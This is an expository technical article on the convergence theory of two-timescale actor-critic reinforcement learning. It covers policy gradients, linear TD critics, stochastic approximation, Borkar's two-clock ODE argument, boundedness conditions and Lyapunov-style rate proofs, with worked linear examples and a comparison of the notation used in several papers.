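# Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Learning: Why It Converges and How It Relates to Leader-Follower Updates

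## Actors, critics and learning from noisy updates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial to choose actions that bring a high reward over time. An actor-critic method has two learners. The actor is the policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation. The critic estimates how well the current policy does, and the actor uses that estimate to update. Both learn at the same time from the same stream of experience. In a two-timescale method, the critic takes larger steps than the actor, and the ratio of the critic's step size to the actor's grows without limit during training. Vijay Konda and John Tsitsiklis proved around 2000 that methods of this kind converge under stated conditions, and newer proofs are still often compared with theirs.

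### The decision problem

The standard model of the task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $p(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An early example is a pole hinged to a cart, which a controller must keep upright by pushing the cart left or right. The state consists of the positions and speeds of the cart and pole. The controller gets feedback only when the pole falls or the cart hits the end of its track, which may be long after the push that caused the failure.

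A parameterised policy $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and this probability varies smoothly with a parameter vector $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. By contrast, a method that always takes the action with the highest estimated value can switch actions after a tiny change in one estimate. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, by Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, identifies such jumps as a key obstacle to convergence proofs.

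Two measures of long-run performance $J(\theta)$ are common. The discounted return sums all future rewards, weighting a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The average reward is the mean reward per step over an endless run. *On Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Konda and Tsitsiklis, 2003) uses an average cost, which the actor minimises; most later papers maximise a reward, which changes only the sign. The average criterion makes sense when the starting state has no lasting effect, so that each policy has a stationary distribution $\mu_\theta(s)$, the long-run share of time spent in state $s$.

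The value function $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi_\theta$ from then on. Under the average criterion the plain sum of rewards would grow for ever, so the definition subtracts the average first:

$$Q_\theta(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\big(r_t-J(\theta)\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\;a_0=a\Big].$$

Averaging $Q_\theta(s,a)$ over the policy's own actions gives the state value $V_\theta(s)$. The difference $Q_\theta(s,a)-V_\theta(s)$ is the advantage of action $a$, which measures how much better than average things go after this one choice.

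### The gradient and its noise

The actor improves by moving $\theta$ along the gradient of $J$. That looks hard to compute, because a change in $\theta$ alters which states the process visits as well as which actions the policy takes there, and the first effect depends on an environment nobody has a formula for. The policy gradient theorem removes the problem:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_s \mu_\theta(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q_\theta(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a|s).$$

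$\mu_\theta(s)$ weights each state by how often the policy visits it, and $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ weights each action by how often the policy takes it there. $Q_\theta(s,a)$ scores the action, and $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. No derivative of $\mu_\theta$ appears, so a program can estimate the expression by running the policy and averaging. Sutton and colleagues proved this formula for the average criterion and for discounted return from a fixed start state, where discounted visit counts replace $\mu_\theta$.

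The policy gradient estimate can be correct on average and still very noisy, as a toy problem with one state and two actions shows. The actions give rewards of 101 and 100, and the policy chooses the first with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The expected reward is $J=100+p$, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$, or 0.25 when $p$ is one half. The estimate from one sampled action is the reward times $\nabla\log\pi$, which at that $p$ is $+0.5$ for the first action and $-0.5$ for the second, so the estimate is either $50.5$ or $-50$. Its mean is 0.25, the true slope, but each sample is about 200 times too large in magnitude.

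Subtracting 100.5, the average value of the state, from each reward before multiplying makes both samples exactly 0.25. Subtracting a baseline can greatly reduce the variance. It leaves the mean unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action, because the action probabilities always sum to one and their gradients therefore sum to zero.

A critic can supply that baseline. Without one, the classic REINFORCE method uses the observed return in place of $Q_\theta$, and in a long task the return includes the randomness of every later step. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Policy Gradient Methods* compares REINFORCE with and without a learned baseline on a small corridor task, averaged over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes. The version with the baseline learned much faster and used an actor step size of $2^{-9}$, sixteen times the $2^{-13}$ that worked best for plain REINFORCE.

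### How the critic learns

The critic in most convergence proofs is linear. Each state has a known feature vector $\phi(s)$, and the estimate of its value is $\phi(s)^\top w$, where $w$ holds the critic's parameters. The critic learns $w$ by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which corrects the estimate for one state using the reward just received and the estimate for the next state. In the version that Panda and Bhatnagar (2026), in *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm*, analyse, each step of experience drives these updates:

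$$\delta_k=r_k-\hat J_k+\phi(s_{k+1})^\top w_k-\phi(s_k)^\top w_k,$$

$$w_{k+1}=w_k+\alpha_k\,\delta_k\,\phi(s_k),\qquad \theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\beta_k\,\delta_k\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_k}(a_k|s_k).$$

Here $\hat J_k$ is a running estimate of the average reward, which a third update of the same kind maintains at the critic's speed. The algorithm also clips $w$ and $\theta$ to bounded sets. The TD error $\delta_k$ is positive when a step turned out better than the critic's estimate. For discounted problems, $\hat J_k$ drops out and $\gamma$ multiplies the next state's value.

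If $\theta$ stays fixed, the critic's average update direction is $A_\theta w+b_\theta$, where $A_\theta=\mathbb{E}[\phi(s)(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top]$ and $b_\theta=\mathbb{E}[(r-J(\theta))\phi(s)]$. If $A_\theta$ is negative definite, the update pulls $w$ towards the critic's limit $w^*(\theta)$, the one point where this direction is zero.

The actor can use the same $\delta_k$ because, if the value estimate were exact, the expectation of $\delta_k$ given a state and action would be the advantage of that action. Because $\delta_k$ contains the randomness of only one step rather than all future steps, it has much lower variance, but it can be biased. If no choice of $w$ reproduces the true values, the value estimate at $w^*(\theta)$ is wrong, and so is the direction the actor follows, however long training runs. Panda and Bhatnagar's error bound therefore includes a term for the features' approximation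 error that does not shrink with time.

Konda and Tsitsiklis give a second reason for having a critic. An actor-only method estimates a new gradient after each policy change and discards what it learned before. A critic retains what it learned from old experience, which stays useful as long as $\theta$ changes slowly.

### Stochastic approximation

Both updates above have the same form. Write $x$ for the parameters, $h(x)$ for the average direction of the update and $M$ for noise with mean zero:

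$$x_{k+1}=x_k+a_k\,[\,h(x_k)+M_{k+1}\,].$$

Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced this scheme, stochastic approximation, in 1951. Its goal is to find a point where $h(x)=0$ using only noisy observations of $h$. The simplest case is the running average. With $a_k=1/(k+1)$ and the update $x_{k+1}=x_k+a_k(Y_{k+1}-x_k)$, $x_k$ is the mean of the first $k$ samples $Y$.

The step sizes $a_k$ usually have to satisfy two conditions:

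$$\sum_k a_k=\infty,\qquad \sum_k a_k^2<\infty.$$

The first condition, $\sum a_k = \infty$, lets the iterate travel as far as it needs to. If the steps added up to 5 and no update direction were longer than 1, $x$ could never end more than 5 away from its starting point, even if the solution were farther away. The second condition, $\sum a_k^2 < \infty$, limits the noise. If the noise terms are uncorrelated and each has variance at most $\sigma^2$, their accumulated effect $\sum a_kM_{k+1}$ has variance at most $\sigma^2\sum a_k^2$. When that bound is finite, the accumulated effect of the remaining noise shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. With a constant step it does not, and $x$ keeps fluctuating around the solution.

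Step sizes of the form $1/k^c$ meet both conditions when $c$ is above one half and at most one. At $c=2$ the steps add up to only about 1.64, and the iterate can stall. At $c=1/2$ the squares form the harmonic series $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$, which diverges and so violates the second condition. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Panda and Bhatnagar state one of their high-probability bounds for a critic with $c=1/2$. A schedule that violates the condition is therefore a reason to check the proof more closely, but it does not by itself refute the claim.

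### Two learners at once

The theory of a single noisy equation assumes that $h$ is a fixed function, but neither learner in an actor-critic method has one. The critic's target $w^*(\theta)$ moves whenever the actor does. The actor's average direction approximates $\nabla J$ only once $w$ is close to $w^*(\theta)$, and until then the actor may be ascending a different function. If the actor moves too fast, the critic's estimates reflect a mix of past policies. Errors in those estimates then push the actor to new policies, for which the critic is wrong again.

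A simple remedy is a nested loop, which holds $\theta$ fixed, trains the critic until it is nearly right, updates the actor once, and repeats. Each half is then an ordinary single-equation problem. This is close to policy iteration, the classical method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. According to Hamza and Chen (2026), in *Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, most results that reached the best known growth rate for the number of samples needed had relied on nesting. Practitioners, however, mostly update both learners at every step. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (2026) describes the nested loop as convenient for analysis but impractical to use.

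Two-timescale updates keep the single loop and use step sizes to get the effect of nesting. Suppose the critic uses $\alpha_k=1/k^{0.6}$ and the actor $\beta_k=1/k$. Both schedules satisfy the two Robbins-Monro conditions, and the ratio $\alpha_k/\beta_k=k^{0.4}$ is about 16 at step 1,000 and about 250 at step one million. While the actor's steps add up to 0.1, the critic's add up to roughly 1.6 around step 1,000 and 25 around step one million. The result resembles a nested loop whose inner loop keeps getting longer without anyone setting its length. The policy changes so slowly that the critic has nearly finished learning its values before the policy moves much. Vivek Borkar's 1996 theorem on paired noisy updates makes this argument a formal convergence result.

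A single-loop method updates both learners at each step. It is single-timescale only if the ratio of their step sizes also stays constant, as it does in Hamza and Chen's algorithm.

### Where the method came from

The pole-on-a-cart example comes from Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*. Their system had two adaptive elements. One searched for good pushes, and the other learned to turn the rare failure signal into a moment-to-moment evaluation. The convergence theory came later, when Borkar and Konda (1997), in *The actor-critic algorithm as multi-time-scale stochastic approximation*, recast the 1983 idea as a pair of noisy updates at two speeds. Borkar and Konda (1999) analysed several variants, including distributed ones whose parts update asynchronously. Panda and Bhatnagar credit the 1999 paper with the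 first asymptotic convergence analysis, but the 1997 abstract already lists one.

Those results covered policies and values stored in lookup tables, with one entry per state or state-action pair, which is impractical for large problems. *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, a 1999 conference paper by Konda and Tsitsiklis, used parameterised policies and a linear critic instead, and outlined a proof. Their 2003 paper gave the full proof and extended it to continuous states and actions. Sutton and colleagues independently published closely related results in the same 1999 proceedings, but in their convergence theorem the value estimate converges fully before each policy step, as in a nested loop.

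### Leaders, followers and symbols

The same structure can also be described in game theory as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice first and a follower then makes the choice that is best for itself given the leader's, called its best response. *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026) defines a Stackelberg equilibrium as a pair of choices in which the follower plays its best response and the leader's choice is optimal given that response. In these terms, the actor is the leader, the critic is the follower, and $w^*(\theta)$ is the critic's best response. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses two-timescale learning rates so that a fast follower tracks its best response to a slow leader. Whether the leader also needs the total derivative, which includes the effect of its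 choice on the follower's response, is a separate question.

Notation varies enough between papers to cause real mistakes.

| Quantity | Symbol | Panda and Bhatnagar | Konda and Tsitsiklis (2003) | Hamza and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's parameters | $\theta$ | $\theta$ | $\theta$ | the policy table $\pi$ |
| Critic's parameters | $w$ | $v$ | $r$ | the value table $Q$ |
| Actor's step size (small) | $\beta_k$ | $\beta_t$ | $\beta_k$ | $\omega_t$ |
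| Critic's step size (large) | $\alpha_k$ | $\alpha_t$ | $\gamma_k$ | $\alpha_t$ |
| Timescale ratio $\alpha_k/\beta_k$ | $\tau$ | no symbol | no symbol | $1/C_r$ |
| Long-run performance | $J(\theta)$ | $L(\theta)$, a reward | $\bar\alpha(\theta)$, a cost | discounted $Q^\pi$ |

In Konda and Tsitsiklis's paper, $\alpha_k$ is the running estimate of the average cost, not a step size, and in Hamza and Chen's, $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how random the policy is. Some papers swap $\alpha$ and $\beta$, as in the usual presentation of gradient-TD methods, which learn a value function with the help of a second, faster estimate. There $\alpha$ is the slow step and $\beta$ the fast one, so $\alpha/\beta\to0$ means the same as $\beta_k/\alpha_k\to0$ in the symbols above. The safe way to read any such condition is to find which update each letter multiplies.

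## Writing the algorithm as a fast and a slow equation

The theorem behind two-timescale proofs is not specific to reinforcement learning. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed any pair of noisy updates in which each variable's direction may depend on both variables. With $w$ for the fast variable and $\theta$ for the slow one, the scheme is

$$w_{k+1}=w_k+\alpha_k\,[\,g(\theta_k,w_k)+M_{k+1}\,],$$

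$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\beta_k\,[\,f(\theta_k,w_k)+N_{k+1}\,],\qquad \beta_k/\alpha_k\to 0.$$

Here $g$ and $f$ are the average directions of the critic and actor updates, and $M$ and $N$ are zero-mean noise. For a linear critic whose average-reward estimate has converged, $g(\theta,w)=A_\theta w+b_\theta$. (Strictly, that estimate is one more component of $w$.) The actor's direction $f(\theta,w)$ is the expected value of $\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$, which depends on $w$ because the TD error $\delta$ does.

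### Treating step sizes as time

Borkar's proof uses the ODE method, which compares the noisy iterates (the successive parameter values) with the solution of an ordinary differential equation. Lennart Ljung and several others developed it in the 1970s. It is easiest to follow for a single learner, $x_{k+1}=x_k+a_k[h(x_k)+M_{k+1}]$. Without the noise $M_{k+1}$, this is Euler's method for solving $x'=h(x)$, which moves in the current direction for a short time $a_k$ and then recomputes the direction. Each step size therefore acts as a length of time, and the total time after $k$ updates is $t_k=a_0+\dots+a_{k-1}$. The ODE method joins the points $(t_k, x_k)$ into a path and compares it with the exact solution that starts from the same place.

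Over a window of fixed length $T$ on this clock, the two paths differ for three reasons. The first is that the steps are not infinitely small, but this error vanishes as they shrink. The second is accumulated noise, which also shrinks in later windows. With $a_k=1/k$, a window of length 1 that starts at step 1,000 ends near step 2,718, and the squared steps in it sum to about 0.0006. The accumulated noise then has a standard deviation about 2.5% as large as that of a single noise term. For a window that starts at step one million, the figure is 0.08%.

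The last source of error is feedback, because once the paths separate, they follow $h$ at different points and the gap can widen. If $h$ is Lipschitz, meaning that $|h(x)-h(y)|\le L|x-y|$ for some constant $L$, Gronwall's inequality limits the widening over a window of length $T$ to a factor of about $e^{LT}$. This factor can be large, but it does not depend on when the window starts, so the gap over the window goes to zero as the window moves later.

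Borkar and Meyn (2000), in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, show how convergence follows. Suppose every solution of $x'=h(x)$ approaches one point $x^*$, and the iterates stay in a bounded set. Let $T$ be long enough that any solution starting in that set is within $\delta/2$ of $x^*$ after time $T$. From some window on, the gap between the iterates and the solution is also below $\delta/2$, so the iterates end that window within $\delta$ of $x^*$. We then restart the solution from the current iterate. Because $x^*$ is stable, a solution that starts within $\delta$ of it stays within a slightly larger distance $\varepsilon$. The iterates stay close to that solution and end the next window within $\delta$ again, and the argument repeats for every later window. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, $x_k\to x^*$.

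### Two clocks

With two step sizes there are two possible clocks, and Borkar's argument uses them one after the other.

Begin with the fast clock, which advances by $\alpha_k$ at each update. Suppose the iterates are bounded, so that $|f|$ never exceeds some constant $C$. Apart from the noise, which averages out as before, $\theta$ moves during a window of length $T$ by at most

$$\sum_i \beta_i\,C=\sum_i\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha_i}\,\alpha_i\,C\;\lesssim\;C\,T\,\max_i\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha_i}.$$

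The ratio of the slow step size to the fast one goes to zero, so when time is measured by the fast step sizes, $\theta$ hardly moves in late windows. The pair then follows $w'=g(\theta,w)$ with $\theta$ held constant. If $w^*(\theta)$ attracts every solution of that equation, then $w_k-w^*(\theta_k)\to0$, whether or not $\theta$ converges.

Now switch to the slow clock, which advances by $\beta_k$. The actor's update can be rewritten as

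$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\beta_k\,[\,f(\theta_k,w^*(\theta_k))+e_k+N_{k+1}\,],\qquad |e_k|\le L\,|w_k-w^*(\theta_k)|.$$

The fast-clock argument has already shown that $e_k\to0$. Over a slow window of length $T$ these errors add up to roughly $T\max_k|e_k|$ at most, which also vanishes. So $\theta$ follows the reduced equation

$$\theta'=f(\theta,w^*(\theta)).$$

If one point $\theta^*$ attracts every solution of the reduced equation, the pair $(\theta_k,w_k)$ converges to $(\theta^*,w^*(\theta^*))$ with probability one.

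The two learners' dependence on each other is also an obstacle to the proof. *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2020) explains that neither variable can be shown to converge without some guarantee about the other's convergence. Borkar's first step avoids this problem because it requires only that $\theta$ change slowly, which the step sizes guarantee.

### The conditions, and what fails without them

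Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates the 1997 theorem before generalising it. Its conditions are these.

1. The functions $f$, $g$ and $w^*$ are Lipschitz. A differential equation can be stable while its noisy or even noiseless iterates explode if the direction grows too fast. The equation $x'=-x^3$ always leads to zero, but Euler steps of size 0.1 from $x=5$ go to $-7.5$, then to about 34.7, and on outwards. The condition on $w^*$ has a separate use. If $w^*$ had a jump, a tiny change of policy could move the critic's target a long way, and a slow actor would no longer mean a slowly moving target.

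2. Given everything that has happened so far, the noise has mean zero, and its variance is at most a constant times $1+|\theta|^2+|w|^2$. A persistent bias moves the resting point. If the reduced equation is $\theta'=-\theta$ and the actor's noise has mean 0.1 instead of zero, $\theta$ settles at 0.1.

3. Both step sizes satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions, and $\beta_k/\alpha_k\to0$. Without the vanishing ratio, $\theta$ keeps moving on the fast clock, and the reduced equation can be wrong even about whether the system is stable.

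4. For each fixed $\theta$, the equation $w'=g(\theta,w)$ has exactly one point that attracts all solutions. If instead $w'=w-w^3$, the fast variable settles at $1$ or at $-1$ depending on where it starts, and "the reduced equation" no longer refers to one equation.

5. The reduced equation has exactly one point that attracts all solutions. Without this the iterates may have several places to end up, or may circulate for ever.

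6. The iterates stay bounded with probability one.

Actor-critic methods most obviously violate condition 5, since $J(\theta)$ usually has several local optima. The theorem then no longer guarantees a single limit, but a weaker conclusion holds. Karmakar (2020), in *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise*, states the standard version for one equation. The iterates approach an internally chain transitive set, which is roughly a region where one can travel from any point to any other by following solutions and making arbitrarily small jumps. Both a single equilibrium and a cycle are such regions. To exclude cycles, one looks for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that moves in only one direction along every solution. If $f(\theta,w^*(\theta))$ is the gradient of $J$, then $J$ is a Lyapunov function, because it rises along the reduced equation everywhere except where the gradient is zero.

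Borkar's 2024 result also covers cases where condition 4 fails. If the fast variable cycles at a fixed $\theta$, the slow variable responds to the fast variable's average over the cycle. More generally, the average is taken over an invariant distribution, which gives the share of time the fast equation spends near each value of $w$. Several such distributions can exist for the same $\theta$, so the slow variable follows a differential inclusion, which allows a set of directions at each point instead of one. Which distribution the noise selects is an open problem, so when the critic has several resting points, the theory restricts the actor to a set of possible directions but does not determine which one it follows.

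### A linear example with a threshold

Condition 3 requires a ratio that grows without limit. A small noiseless example shows what a fixed ratio does. With time measured on the slow clock and $\tau=\alpha_k/\beta_k$ constant, let

$$\theta'=2\theta-3w,\qquad w'=\tau(\theta-w).$$

For fixed $\theta$, the fast variable goes to $w^*(\theta)=\theta$. Substituting this into the first equation gives the reduced equation $\theta'=2\theta-3\theta=-\theta$, which is stable. With $w$ held fixed, however, $\theta$ diverges because of the term $2\theta$. The system is stable only because $w$ responds to $\theta$, so the speed of that response matters.

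The full system has the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-3\\ \tau&-\tau\end{pmatrix},$$

with trace $2-\tau$ and determinant $-2\tau+3\tau=\tau$. A two-variable linear system converges to zero from every start exactly when its trace is negative and its determinant positive, and here that means $\tau>2$.

| $\tau$ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.5\pm0.87i$ | growing spiral |
| 2 | $\pm1.41i$ | endless cycle |
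| 10 | $-1.55$ and $-6.45$ | convergence |
| 100 | $-1.03$ and $-97$ | convergence, close to the reduced equation |

At $\tau=1$, $\theta$ rises and $w$ responds too slowly. By the time $w$ is large enough to reverse $\theta$, it is large enough to push $\theta$ far past zero, and each swing is bigger than the last. Between $\tau=2$ and about 7.5 the system converges, but it spirals inwards, which the reduced equation cannot do. At $\tau=100$ one eigenvalue is close to $-1$, the rate in the reduced equation, and the other is close to $-\tau$, the rate at which $w$ recovers. For large $\tau$ the slow eigenvalue is about $-1-3/\tau$, so the reduced equation becomes accurate only gradually as $\tau$ grows.

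So a finite ratio can be enough. The trouble is that the required size does not appear in the reduced equation. Replace the actor's equation by $\theta'=a\theta-(a+1)w$ and leave the other as it is. Then $w^*(\theta)=\theta$ and $\theta'=-\theta$ as before, whatever $a$ is, but the trace is now $a-\tau$ and the threshold is $\tau=a$. With $a=20$ a ratio of 10 fails. The threshold compares how strongly the actor's direction changes with $\theta$ at a fixed critic with how fast the critic recovers. In an actor-critic method, the recovery rate depends on the eigenvalues of $A_\theta$, and so on the features, the current policy and the environment's transition probabilities, which nobody knows in advance. (Minimax problems have thresholds of the same kind.)

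If the ratio $\alpha_k/\beta_k$ grows without limit, it eventually passes any threshold, so we don't need to know the threshold in advance. This can take many steps, however. With $\alpha_k=k^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_k=1/k$, the ratio passes 2 at step 6 and 20 at step 1,789. Karmakar lists another valid pair, $\alpha_k=1/k$ and $\beta_k=1/(1+k\log k)$, whose ratio grows like $\log k$ and does not reach 20 until about step 485 million.

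Meanwhile the iterates may move far from their limit. With $a=20$, no noise, the first of these schedules, and a start at $\theta=1$, $w=0$, $\theta$ is about 8,900 after four updates. The theorem still applies, and the pair still converges to zero, but the theorem only describes the limit and doesn't bound how far the iterates move before then.

### Boundedness as a condition in its own right

The two-clock argument relies on Condition 6 throughout. The constant $C$ that limited the motion of $\theta$ and a window length $T$ that works for every starting point both exist only if the iterates stay in a bounded set. The literature calls this property stability, which is easy to confuse with the stability of an equilibrium. A differential equation can have a stable equilibrium while the noisy iterates are unbounded, as the example of $x'=-x^3$ showed.

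Borkar assumes boundedness and remarks that it usually needs a separate proof. Borkar and Meyn call such assumptions a bottleneck in many practical applications of the ODE method. Citing Borkar's theorem without proving boundedness therefore leaves out one of the harder parts of a convergence argument.

Borkar and Meyn gave such an argument for a single equation. They rescale the direction to $h_r(x)=h(rx)/r$, which shows how $h$ behaves at distance $r$ from the origin, and let $r$ grow. For $h(x)=Ax+b$, the rescaled function is $Ax+b/r$, which tends to $h_\infty(x)=Ax$. If the origin attracts the solutions of $x'=h_\infty(x)$, then any very large iterate shrinks by a fixed proportion within a fixed time, and the iterates stay bounded with probability one. Vidyasagar (2026) points out in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* that the test always fails if $h$ grows more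 slowly than $x$, because $h_\infty$ is then zero everywhere. This happens, for example, when an update uses a clipped gradient.

Lakshminarayanan and Bhatnagar (2017), in *A stability criterion for two timescale stochastic approximation schemes*, extended this method to give the first sufficient conditions for stability with two timescales. Their result is for independent noise. Conditions of this type apply the rescaling twice. At a very large scale, the fast equation must have one attracting point for each fixed $\theta$, and the reduced equation built from those points must lead to zero. In the linear example there are no constants to drop, so the rescaled equations are the original ones. Both conditions hold, and a growing ratio keeps the iterates bounded. Deb and Bhatnagar (2021), in *N-Timescale Stochastic Approximation*, extended the conditions to any number of timescales and applied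 them to gradient-TD methods with momentum.

A reinforcement learning critic that learns from one continuous run gets each state from the one before, so its errors are correlated rather than independent. Their mean given the past is not zero, and they cancel only over many steps. *Two Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Controlled Markov noise* (Karmakar and Bhatnagar, 2015) gave the first asymptotic analysis of two-timescale algorithms with such noise. "Controlled" means that the transition probabilities of the noise depend on the current parameters, as they do when the policy being trained also generates the data. The analysis assumes that the iterates stay bounded.

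Projection is a common way to guarantee that the iterates stay bounded. It resets any parameter that leaves a chosen bounded set to the nearest point in that set, as Panda and Bhatnagar's clipping does. This changes the algorithm, so the iterates may stop somewhere else. For example, if the reduced equation leads to $\theta^*=2$ and the chosen set is $[-1,1]$, they stop at 1, where the actor's direction is not zero.

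Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved boundedness under Markov noise without projection. The central step is the inequality

$$|w_k|\le K\Big(1+\max_{i\le k}|\theta_i|\Big),$$

where $K$ is finite but differs from run to run. Most earlier proofs bounded the fast variable by the current value of the slow one, or made stronger assumptions. The current value is an awkward yardstick. Suppose $\theta$ has come down from 1,000 to 1. A critic error of 1% of the earlier size is still 10, ten times the present $\theta$. Measured against the largest $\theta$ so far, the same error is small.

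The proof of the inequality uses the fast timescale. If $w$ is much larger than $\theta$ at the start of a window, the pull towards the critic's limit dominates, and the pair is no larger at the end of the window than at its start. So $w$ can never be much larger than the largest $\theta$ so far. The second half of the proof uses the slow timescale and assumes, for contradiction, that the iterates are unbounded. Dividing by the largest iterate so far gives a path that follows the rescaled reduced equation, whose solutions go to zero. The iterates therefore cannot keep growing past their previous maximum, which contradicts the assumption. Since the iterates are bounded, the usual two-timescale argument gives convergence.

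Mahadevan and colleagues applied the theorem to TD learning with gradient correction and eligibility traces, a method for learning a value function from another policy's data. An eligibility trace is a decaying sum of past features. In this setting it can grow without limit, so earlier proofs had to add projection or truncation. Mahadevan and colleagues leave actor-critic methods to future work. They assume the noise is a Markov chain with one fixed long-run distribution, but when an actor learns from its own experience, every update of $\theta$ changes the chain, so the result does not carry over directly. The available results thus either allow policy-dependent noise but assume boundedness, or prove boundedness only for a chain that does not change.

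The same paper warns that a bound on the mean square of the iterates does not imply that individual runs are bounded. For example, let $x_n$ equal $\sqrt n$ with probability $1/n$ and zero otherwise, independently at each $n$. The mean of $x_n^2$ is always 1. But the probabilities $1/n$ add up to infinity, so with probability one $x_n = \sqrt n$ infinitely often, and the sequence is unbounded. About 14 such spikes are expected in the first million steps. For this reason, Mahadevan and colleagues reject a 2025 almost-sure convergence claim by Chandak, Haque and Bambos.

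### A proof that delivers boundedness as a conclusion

Vidyasagar's paper takes another route and does without the comparison of paths. The martingale approach tracks a single non-negative number $V_k$ that measures how far the pair is from its goal. It combines the size of $\theta_k-\theta^*$ with the size of the critic's gap $w_k-w^*(\theta_k)$. The aim is to show that, on average given the past,

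$$\mathbb{E}[V_{k+1}\mid\text{past}]\le(1+p_k)V_k+q_k-r_k,$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ come from the noise and have finite sums, and $r_k\ge0$ is the progress made. A theorem of Robbins and Siegmund from 1971 then implies that $V_k$ converges to a finite value with probability one and that the total progress $\sum r_k$ is finite. Boundedness follows at once. If the slow steps add up to infinity and $r_k$ is at least a fixed multiple of $\beta_kV_k$, the only possible limit of $V_k$ is zero.

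The linear example shows where the ratio enters. Write $e=w-\theta$ for the critic's gap and try $V=\tfrac12\theta^2+\tfrac12e^2$. Along the differential equations,

$$V'=-\theta^2-2\theta e-(\tau-3)e^2,$$

which is negative away from the origin exactly when $\tau>4$. Giving the second term three times the weight cancels the cross term and improves the bound to $\tau>3$. The true threshold is 2. Proofs of this kind give a ratio that is large enough, not the smallest one, and the answer varies with the function one happens to choose.

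Vidyasagar derives a general threshold for the ratio $\beta/\alpha$ from constants of the system, but the printed formula is wrong because it multiplies by a term that the derivation subtracts. As a result, it permits a larger ratio when the actor's motion disturbs the critic more strongly, although it should permit a smaller one. The convergence theorem still holds, because it needs only some positive threshold and a ratio that falls below it.

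The paper's remark that boundedness does not need the ratio condition is also too strong. With $\alpha_k=\beta_k=1/k$ in the linear example, the individual equations meet all the stated assumptions, but the iterates grow like $\sqrt k$ because the eigenvalues at $\tau=1$ have real part one half. The inequality for $V_k$ holds with $r_k\ge0$ only once the ratio is below the threshold.

The method requires stricter assumptions. Both equations must approach their equilibria exponentially fast from any starting point, and there can be only one equilibrium, which excludes a $J$ with several local optima. The noise may be biased, but the bias must fade quickly enough that its sum, weighted by the step sizes, is finite. Correlated data from a single run does not meet this condition, because the bias it produces at each step averages out over time but does not fade.

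In return the method gives rates. The abstract announces different rates for the fast and the slow variable, and these take the form of two sums that are finite with probability one:

$$\sum_k\alpha_k\,|w_k-w^*(\theta_k)|^2<\infty,\qquad\sum_k\beta_k\,|\theta_k-\theta^*|^2<\infty.$$

The critic's errors have larger weights, so they must shrink faster for the sum to be finite. If the squared gaps fall like powers of $k$, the critic's must fall faster than $k^{-0.4}$ when $\alpha_k=k^{-0.6}$, while any negative power is enough for the actor's when $\beta_k=1/k$.

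The explicit rate theorem bounds both variables' squared errors with the same exponent. Both errors fall faster than $k^{-\eta}$ for any $\eta<1$ when $\beta_k$ is of order $1/k$ and $\alpha_k$ is of order $k^{-(1-\Delta)}$, with $\Delta$ as small as one likes. The best earlier rate for the unmodified algorithm was $k^{-2/3}$, from *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*. Konda and Tsitsiklis had already derived the limiting distribution of the slow variable's error for linear pairs in *Convergence rate of linear two-time-scale stochastic approximation*.

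The new rate requires a large enough constant in $\beta_k$, although the theorem does not state this. If the reduced equation is $\theta'=-\theta$ and $\beta_k=0.1/k$, then $\theta^2$ falls only like $k^{-0.2}$ even without noise. Also, the ratio $\alpha_k/\beta_k$ grows very slowly when $\Delta$ is small. With equal constants in $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the ratio passes 2 after 1,024 steps and 20 only after about ten trillion. A larger constant in $\alpha_k$ makes the ratio reach a given value sooner, but choosing that constant well again requires some idea of the threshold.

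## Checking that the critic keeps up with a changing policy

Konda and Tsitsiklis proved in 2003 that the parameters of a linear critic stay bounded and approach $w^*(\theta_k)$ even though the actor keeps changing the policy that generates the data. The general theorems above do not establish this. Konda and Tsitsiklis's theorem requires the conditions on the critic to hold with the same constants for every $\theta$, but it does not require $\theta$ to stay bounded. Most of the work in applying the theorem is checking that the conditions hold uniformly in this way.

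### The critic's updates

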